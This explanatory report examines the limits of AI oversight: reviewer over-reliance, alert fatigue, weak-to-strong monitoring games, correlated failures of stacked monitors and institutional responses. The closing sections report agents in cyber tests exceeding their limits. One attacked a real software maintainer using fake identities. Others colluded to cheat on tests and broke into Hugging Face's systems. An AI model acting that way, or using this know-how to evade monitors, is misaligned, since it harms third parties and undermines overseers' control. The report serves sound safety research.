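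Training may not solve the problem. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The result suggests that telling overseers about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, will not be enough.

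People can still do better overall with AI. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the reading workload by 44%. A hospital can reasonably accept some over-reliance in return for those gains. Over-reliance is a bigger problem in oversight, because the purpose of oversight is to catch the system's mistakes, and reviewers did badly when the system was wrong.

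### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers might also get worse at the underlying work if they stop doing it themselves. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Sánchez reports that in the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. In the three months after, the figure for colonoscopies without AI was 22.4%. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

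A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The rate for experienced doctors was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, and for inexperienced doctors it was 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

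The Norwegian study followed the same doctors through planned phases, which makes it somewhat more convincing, though several of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced doctors while they were using it, so they may never have depended on it. Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven. Both studies covered fairly short periods of AI use, while the concern in the World Economic Forum piece is about people such as lawyers who spend two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none.

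### A million actions a day

Even a skilled reviewer has limited time. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then sends people

- 0.9 × 10 = 9 real cases, and
- 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Fewer than 1% of the 1,009 flags are real. At ten minutes each, they would keep 21 people busy for eight hours.

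Hospitals already have a milder form of this problem. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of a sepsis alert system that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. About 88% of its alerts were false, so about one in eight was real, compared with one in 112 in the example. The system also missed two thirds of cases.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that more flags can make oversight worse, because each one uses up some of the reviewer's attention and pushes them towards approving everything. It suggests that a monitor sending its reviewer five hundred actions a day may be less safe than one sending five, though most people would guess the opposite.

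Some more invented figures show how this can happen. If tired reviewers recognise half of the real cases among the 1,009 flags, the company stops 4.5 harmful actions a day. Suppose it makes the monitor less sensitive, so that it catches only 70% of harmful actions but wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless ones. Reviewers then get about 107 flags a day, of which 7 are real. If they have time to recognise 90% of those, the company stops 6.3 harmful actions a day, even though the monitor catches fewer.

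Companies try to send people only the decisions that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some risky tasks. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. This seems right but incomplete, because something has to recognise those actions in advance, and an agent that is confidently wrong would not report uncertainty.

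### When a weaker system supervises a stronger one

Since people can't read a million actions, developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An AI monitor doesn't get tired, but it may be less capable than the system it watches and may share its blind spots.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how much a difference in capability matters. They treat oversight as a game between a supervisor, which they call the Guard, and an opponent called Houdini that tries to defeat it. Each has an Elo rating, like those used to rank chess players. The Guard's chance of winning is

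p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400)),

where G and H are the two players' ratings at that particular game. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 200 points behind, it wins 24% of the time, and at 400 points behind, 9%.

Engels and colleagues measure general ability separately from skill at a game, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that skill at the game stays flat while a model is too weak to play properly, then rises in a straight line with general ability, then levels off once further ability no longer helps. How steeply it rises can differ between the Guard's role and Houdini's, so a 400-point lead in general ability may translate into a lead of much more or much less than 400 points in the game.

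A weak supervisor can also oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that the Guard has a 400-point advantage when both players are equally able, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against an opponent with 400 more points of general ability, the Guard has a 50% chance of success. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps covers 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so the overall chance is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%. With four steps, the overall chance drops to 52% because there are more chances to fail.

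Engels and colleagues had language models play four games and fitted lines to the results. They used those lines to estimate how often a supervisor would succeed against an opponent whose general capability score was 400 points higher, assuming the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
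| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The trend is more encouraging, since stronger models were better judges but hardly better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger models improved more as attackers than as supervisors, mainly because more of their altered programs worked. The working programs were no harder to detect.

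The model leaves out a lot. The opponents deceived because researchers told them to, and a system with its own aims might behave differently. Role-playing an escape is also much easier than escaping. The calculation for chains treats the steps as independent, although a supervisor corrupted at one step could spoil all the later ones. Real overseers may also be able to take away a system's tools or examine its internals, which the games don't include.

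A gap of 400 points is also large. On the Chatbot Arena scale, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The gap is much smaller when a company uses one leading model to monitor another, so these percentages don't describe today's monitors. They would be more relevant if a company stopped trusting its newest models and had to supervise them with much older ones.

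Better procedures have not so far made up for a weak monitor. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five monitoring methods with five models on two kinds of task, and no method was best throughout. GPT-4o improved a great deal when it judged a debate about the agent's behaviour without seeing the record of it, while GPT-5 did well by reading the record alone. The smaller GPT-4o-mini improved less with every method. On tasks where agents could cheat to score well, an agent's reasoning sometimes misled the judge, so showing a monitor more information can make its judgements worse.

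### Why a monitor's score depends on its test cases

Estimates of how well a monitor works, such as the 90% in the example above, come from tests on cases of bad behaviour. Before release there are no real cases, so developers make them up. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of clumsy misbehaviour and 40% of subtle misbehaviour. If nine tenths of the test cases are clumsy, its measured miss rate is 4.9%. If half are, the same monitor's measured miss rate is 20.5%. Nobody knows which mixture of test cases is closer to how the system would misbehave.

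UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of harmful cases, depending on how the researchers had prepared them. With ten harmful actions a day, the monitor would miss about 7 a year at the lowest rate and about 840 at the highest.

Real examples are useful for testing a monitor, but they are biased towards bad behaviour that people can recognise. UK AISI built a monitor to count attempts at cheating in its capability tests and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. The check reveals little about the kinds of cheating that both people and the monitor overlook, which is one reason AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. A developer should treat a monitor's measured catch rate as an upper estimate unless it has good evidence that the test cases were hard enough.

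### When checking is easier than doing

The usual reply to worries about weak reviewers is that checking work is easier than doing it. Someone who can't write a good program can still see when a program has crashed, and a small computer can check a formal proof that it could not have found. If this were true of all work, reviewers could supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

The assumption holds for some work. Sánchez suggests that AI support helped in cancer screening because the system pointed to one spot in an image, which the doctor could examine with little effort. A doctor checking an open-ended diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Perhaps the physicians couldn't tell when the model was right, but the trial did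 not test this.

| What the reviewer wants to know | How checking compares with doing the work |
|---|---|
| Does the program give the right answer for this input? | Much easier, if the right answer is known |
| Is the spot that the system flagged a tumour? | Easier, because the reviewer looks in one place |
| Does the program meet every requirement? | Easier only for someone who thinks of the right tests |
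| Did the system miss a tumour? | About as hard, since the reviewer must search the whole image |
| Is this diagnosis right? | About as hard |

Checking is easiest when the reviewer knows what to look for and can confirm it with a quick test. For example, a reviewer can easily identify an unauthorised payment if they know what the agent was allowed to spend. Confirming that a long session contains nothing harmful is harder, because the reviewer has to check all of it. Judging whether an agent did its best on a piece of research is also harder, and might require repeating the experiment.

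People also seem to defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify, a pattern reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. More capable agents will take on more work that is hard to verify, so a reviewer's good record on easy checks is weak evidence of how well they will do on hard ones.

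## Whether different safeguards rest on the same assumptions

A developer that uses several safeguards hopes that one will catch what another misses. Suppose it has three, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But suppose a fifth of each safeguard's misses come from a single cause that defeats all three at once. Together they then miss about

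0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08^3 ≈ 2%

of harmful actions, or twenty times as many. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause. The 0.08 is what each safeguard misses for reasons of its own.

This calculation uses the beta-factor model from reliability engineering, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, here 0.2. For n safeguards that each miss a share q of cases, the joint miss rate is roughly

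βq + ((1 − β)q)^n.

The number of safeguards affects only the second term. A fourth safeguard would lower the joint rate in the example from 2.05% to 2.00%. If all misses were independent, it would cut the rate tenfold.

The model simplifies by treating the safeguards as identical and assuming that a common cause always defeats all of them, when a real one might defeat two out of three. Engineers also have to estimate β, usually from expert judgement, a checklist or records of past failures. The checklist in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Even at 1%, the three safeguards would miss twice as much as they would if they failed independently.

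Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is a property that exposes several components to the root cause. For example, two pressure sensors may both fail because solids (the root cause) plug the tap they share (the coupling factor). In AI oversight, a shared assumption is a coupling factor, and whatever makes the assumption false is the root cause.

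### Where the safeguards overlap

The main safeguards do rest on some of the same assumptions, though no single assumption supports all of them.

| Safeguard | Does it need the model to act the same in tests as in use? | Does it need informative written reasoning? | Does it need a reviewer who recognises bad behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | No | No | No |
| Capability tests | Yes, since the model must try its best | Partly, to spot deliberate failure | Not when a program scores the result |
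| Propensity tests | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Monitors that read reasoning | Only for estimates of how well they work | Yes | Yes |
| Monitors that read only actions | Only for estimates of how well they work | No | Yes |
| Human review of flags | No | Often | Yes |
| Incident investigation | No | Often | Yes |

The most common of these assumptions is that reviewers can recognise bad behaviour. Informative reasoning from the model matters to almost as many safeguards, but some can work without it. With GPT-6 Astra, monitors that read only the model's reasoning mostly did worse than with the previous model, while monitors that saw only its actions did better. The two kinds of monitor therefore did not fail together in this case.

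Some safeguards depend on one another more directly. Schulz (2025) proposes a two-part safety case for monitoring the chain of thought. The developer must show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without written reasoning, and that monitors can detect any dangerous capability that requires written reasoning. The first part is an inability argument, so a model that underperforms on capability tests also undermines the case for the monitor.

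Human reviewers often see only what the monitor flags, so they can't catch what it misses. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and reviewers miss 10% of the harmful actions it sends them, together they miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. Two independent reviewers with the same miss rate who each checked everything would together miss 1%. Compute thresholds in law have a similar effect. They share none of the three assumptions in the table, but a model below the threshold may never be subject to the other safeguards.

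An AI system could also help build the safeguards that later monitor it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this problem with Google DeepMind's safety case, which assumed that oversight of AI systems inside the company would be at least as strong as oversight of employees. The reviewers object that if AI systems contribute to the monitors, evaluators and logging tools, oversight becomes one of the things a system could attack. A single untrustworthy model could then weaken several layers of oversight that appear separate.

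### UK AISI's survey of what could go wrong

UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* covers the same topic more systematically. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature, and added their own analysis. The report lists four things overseers can observe: a system's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and its messages to other AI systems. It also identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade.

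Taylor and colleagues rated each of these problems for severity and likelihood. The highest of the four severity levels means the problem would substantially compromise a way of observing the system and leave no clear fallback. Likelihood is the chance that the problem will reach its stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance. The ratings are judgements, and the experts disagreed on several important points.

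Each rating concerns one problem, so readers can't simply multiply them. Suppose three problems each have a 60% chance of occurring. If they are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one occurs and a 22% chance that all three do. If they have the same cause and always occur together, both figures are 60%. A shared cause therefore makes it more likely that oversight stays intact, but also more likely that everything fails at once, which matters more to a developer counting on fallbacks.

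The report gives reasons to expect that the same causes could weaken several safeguards. Today's systems reason, store memories and communicate with one another in text. If developers moved all three into internal representations that people can't read, they would weaken the monitoring of both reasoning and messages, and leave investigators less to examine afterwards. A broader cause, which Taylor considers the main problem, is that models are getting better at subverting oversight, recognising their situation and doing work that people find hard to understand. This would affect tests, monitors and human reviewers.

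In May, UK AISI nevertheless judged that existing techniques largely worked well for the systems of the time. Taylor personally thought overseers could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things. Both judgements came before Astra, but even the December findings were that monitoring was weaker, not useless. The report also warned that pressures on oversight could compound, and that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties involved. Taylor wants more research on which monitoring methods are likely to fail together, which suggests nobody has good estimates of β for them yet.

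### Overlap among training methods

Training a model to behave well is also a safeguard, and OpenAI relied on it heavily when it released Astra. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether different techniques for doing this would fail under the same conditions. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

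Three of the seven chosen techniques train a model on feedback from people (RLHF), another AI model (RLAIF), or a supervisor weaker than the model (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one. Representation engineering changes a model's internal signals that go with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

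Dung and Mai then judged whether each technique was prone to fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques prone to fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
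| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training produces broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work isn't much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have the same six of the seven weaknesses in the table, and RLHF has five of those six. These are also the techniques developers can most easily add to current training. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since they share only the last weakness in the table. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

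Dung and Mai based the scores on reading and argument, not experiments, and call their analysis highly exploratory. Their text doesn't always match their table. For example, they suggest in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. The yes-or-no scores also don't distinguish a technique that might occasionally fail under some condition from one that almost certainly would. So the table can help identify possible common causes, but it can't supply a value for β.

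Dung and Mai left monitoring and safety tests out of their comparison, but one of the conditions also applies to these safeguards. If judging work is about as hard as doing it, human raters will reward some bad answers during training, and reviewers will accept similar answers once the model is in use. Training that was meant to reduce the need for review would then fail in the same cases as review.

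### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Other models, often from the same company, now do much of this reviewing. miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, describes a system, announced by OpenAI in March 2026, that monitors the company's internal coding agents. The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered about 99.9% of the agents' traffic. Even coverage this high doesn't help with mistakes that the monitor and the agents share.

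Measuring such mistakes takes some care, because two models can agree often just by both being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If the two models matched on 91% of questions, k would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Independent models score 0 and perfectly matched ones score 1.

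Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure. Their version, CAPA, keeps the same formula but treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to each option. For one question, observed agreement is

Σ p_1(o) × p_2(o),

summed over the options o, and c_obs is the average over all questions. The chance term changes to match.

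Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not explain much of the trend.

The researchers also had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The similar models were often more accurate, which justified some of the higher scores, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer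 key, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the chance that two models give the same answer when both are wrong:

P(same answer | both wrong).

Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. In a separate exercise, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and their errors were also correlated.

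Having the same developer raised the agreement rate by only 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by 13.5 points on the first and 5 on the second. A company that switches to another supplier's model for its monitor may therefore gain little independence, especially if both models are among the best available.

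These results are limited as evidence about oversight because they come mostly from multiple-choice questions and from models that are now old. Kim and colleagues also measured whether models choose the same wrong answer, but a developer with two monitors needs to know whether both miss the same harmful action. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation but did not establish its cause.

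### A direct test of stacked safeguards

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) directly measured how often safeguards miss the same harmful actions. The test used 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents. Of these, 560 were harmful enough that a safeguard should have blocked them. The safeguards were four AI models and a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns.

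| Pair of safeguards | Each one's miss rate | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two AI judges missed a harmful action, the other missed it about half the time. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of about 46%, far above the range the industrial checklist gives for sensors. By contrast, the rules' misses were almost independent of the judge's.

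Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of what an independent one would have. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2. A judge from another company, added as a check, gave the same pattern.

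A safeguard's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it added to a combined system. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate by 20%, but AI judges had already caught nearly everything the new rules found, and the combined system caught nothing more. By contrast, the original rules added much more to groups of three judges than a fourth judge did, at least when Yang counted a request for human review as a miss. Counting such requests as catches changed several of the conclusions, though a developer can reasonably do so only if a person will actually review them.

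Fixed rules don't rely on what a model writes about its own reasons, and they don't learn from data. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the general point that barriers are less likely to fail from a common cause if they use different technologies or measure different things. But independence doesn't make a safeguard effective, and the rules missed 52.9% of a set of cases they had not been written for. Yang's test also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

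### Why separate reviewers still fail together

Two reviewers can fail together even when neither has influenced the other, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an old model from software engineering to AI systems that write and check code. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a certain kind of mistake on a task, and t the chance that the checker would miss it. Both vary from task to task. The average chance that a mistake gets through is

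E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E means the average over tasks and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the tasks that are hard for one are also hard for the other.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder errs on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and the checker misses errors at the same rates. If the two fail independently on any given task, an error goes undetected on (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.18) / 2 = 1.64% of tasks. Multiplying their average rates of 10% gives 1%, which is too low because both fail more often on hard tasks.

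The effect also occurs without AI. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ghanem argues that AI makes the problem worse when the model writing the code and the model checking it also share training data, because both will treat the same patterns as normal. Even models from different companies can have learned from much of the same public text. The effects of shared training data and difficult cases are hard to separate in practice. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the overlap between AI judges to the difficulty of the cases, depending on the method.

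The remedy depends on whether safeguards fail together because their models share training or because the cases are hard. A different model might not share the first one's training, but it will still be more likely to make mistakes on hard cases. A formal proof or a fixed rule can help with both problems, but only for the kinds of fault it covers, and neither will reveal that the specification itself was wrong.

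### How institutions come to hold the same beliefs

Institutions also adopt beliefs about AI systems from one another, often from developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to write and follow safety frameworks, but mostly let them choose the methods. If a framework treats a model's failure on a test as proof that the model lacks an ability, a regulator can confirm that the company ran the test as promised, but the company can comply fully and still be wrong about what the model can do. Making the framework legally binding doesn't provide any evidence for its assumptions.

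Ideas can also spread through shared vocabulary. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control over AI appears in SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and some developers' own safety policies, although definitions vary. The World Economic Forum piece finds that every framework for governing AI shares the premise that a human stays in control. Reviewers often miss mistakes, so that premise needs support beyond its popularity.

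Few outside organisations have the skills and access to test the leading models, so the same names keep appearing. The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues in favour of monitoring the chain of thought had authors from leading developers and from METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, which evaluate those developers' models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, published its own brief on the subject in January 2026. Treating the developers, the Forum and the evaluators as separate endorsements would count some of the same people twice.

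Tools spread in a similar way. In May 2026, AISI agreed to work with Australia's institute on best practices, and in June it was publishing parts of the software behind its evaluations. Sharing tools saves effort, makes results comparable and lets more people find bugs. But a poor default setting, such as too small a token budget, could produce the same misleading result in several countries, which would look like successful replication.

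More access doesn't necessarily make an evaluator more independent. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), access to technical information improves an audit but increases security risks, while keeping auditors in-house reduces those risks but raises doubts about their independence. Ghanem adds that the usual tests of independence concern an organisation's staff, management and money. Two organisations could pass all these tests and still rely on the same AI model.

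Evaluators who share methods with developers have still disagreed with them. METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, and UK AISI and Anthropic interpreted one set of behavioural tests differently. The institutions seem to share methods and sources of evidence more than conclusions, which is less worrying than complete agreement would be. But if the evidence is misleading, their disagreements about how to interpret it won't necessarily reveal the problem.

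### Safeguards that need fewer beliefs about capability

Access limits appear to avoid many of these assumptions. An agent without access to a customer database can't leak it, even if its reasoning is dishonest or the reviewer isn't paying attention. But whether the limit holds depends partly on the agent's hacking ability. While studying cheating in its cyber tests, AISI found one attempt that could have succeeded if its infrastructure had been less secure. Developers can no longer rely on tests to show that the leading models are poor hackers, so the assumption that access limits will hold is weakest for the systems that most need them.

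People also choose how much access to give a model. A developer that concludes from a flawed test that a model is harmless may both skip monitoring and grant wider access. The review of DeepMind's safety case predicts that trust in AI systems will grow over time and that permission checks will loosen for the sake of speed. Testers sometimes remove limits on purpose, as in the cyber evaluation described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, where agents with open internet access acted against real people and organisations. A limit that applies to every model by default depends less on test results than one a developer sets after seeing them.

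Liability, the duty to pay for harm, prevents harm only if developers expect to pay, and that depends on what they believe the model can do. It still seems less dependent on knowing a model's abilities than other safeguards are, because a court can award damages for the effects of an ability it didn't predict. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion. A developer that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 has a financial reason to spend up to $1 million on preventing it. If the true chance is 1 in 50, prevention would be worth up to $20 million. The same mistaken test that led the developer to relax its other safeguards would also lead it to spend too little on preventing the accident.

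For liability to work, someone must also notice the harm and trace it to the model, which may require the same logs and written reasoning that monitors use. The company must then have enough money to pay, which is doubtful for a catastrophe. An insurer could correct a developer's optimism by charging more for a risky model, but only if it judged the risk independently instead of relying on the developer's test results.

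## How institutions have responded when an assumption failed

An institution that finds one of its assumptions false can pause whatever relied on it. It can replace the evidence, for instance with a better test. It can also add a safeguard, so that less depends on the assumption, or relax the rule the assumption supported. Pausing, retesting and adding safeguards all take time or money. Relaxing a rule usually saves both, so an institution needs better reasons to do it.

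### UK AISI's tests on the open internet

UK AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against malicious hacking to find out the most an attacker could get out of the models. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

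Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of runs overall, but the rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts them in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. The only other such run was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also assumed that a model with alignment training did not need to be told to leave real people alone. On July 21, four days before the behaviour began, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which was a sign that it trusted models too much. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but in both cases an agent abandons the intended route when that route is hard.

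The failure came to light on July 28, when general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Nobody had been watching the runs as they happened, so the behaviour had gone on for up to three days. Once the alert came, staff stopped every run within about an hour. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made three changes, which AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes:

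- Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and finer controls limit where an agent can go.
- Monitors watch evaluations as they run and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Evaluation designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and they check that the intended solution works. In some of the July runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed.

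On October 1, AISI announced that it could resume most evaluation work. Two months later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's hardest range so far. The pause therefore did not leave Britain without tests of the strongest models for long.

AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. This response is thorough because it removes the need for the assumption that failed, but it relies more on containment, which testers can also misjudge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests by an outside partner. The test set-up was supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.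 Anthropic did not find one of the cases, from January, until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Tighter containment may also make tests less accurate. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to realistic tests, since real attackers use the internet. Without it, a model might score below its true ability or recognise the test more easily. AISI's finer controls are meant to keep tests realistic, but it will be hard to tell how much they lower scores without running the same tests with and without them.

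#### Whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated. If it had simply been misinformed, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation, with up to 16 pieces of information added to the model's summary of its earlier work. Each piece suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

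With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it returned to the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models showed the same kind of gap between what they said and what they did, though for some the gap depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

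These results support AISI's decision to put limits in the environment. An instruction stopped most of the attacks, and one in the original prompt might have stopped more, but a 12% rate is far too high when the target is a real person. The results also weaken the case for relying on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

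It is unclear how much newer models have improved. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test more often. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often. AISI has given METR access to the transcripts for an independent review.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. They were supposed to work separately but had found a way to share what they learned. An investigation by METR and the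 safety research group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents took part in this exchange between July 7 and 13, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026: *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI had assumed that its test environment would contain the models, and it had few other safeguards in place when that assumption proved wrong. It had not applied the protections it gives customers' models because it wanted to measure full ability. It already monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests.

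The company had also not planned for what agents would do when they couldn't succeed honestly. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. UK AISI likewise names a very hard task as one cause of its incident. Evaluators choose hard tasks to find the limits of a model's ability, so the tests most informative about capability may also be the most likely to provoke this behaviour.

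#### Missed warnings

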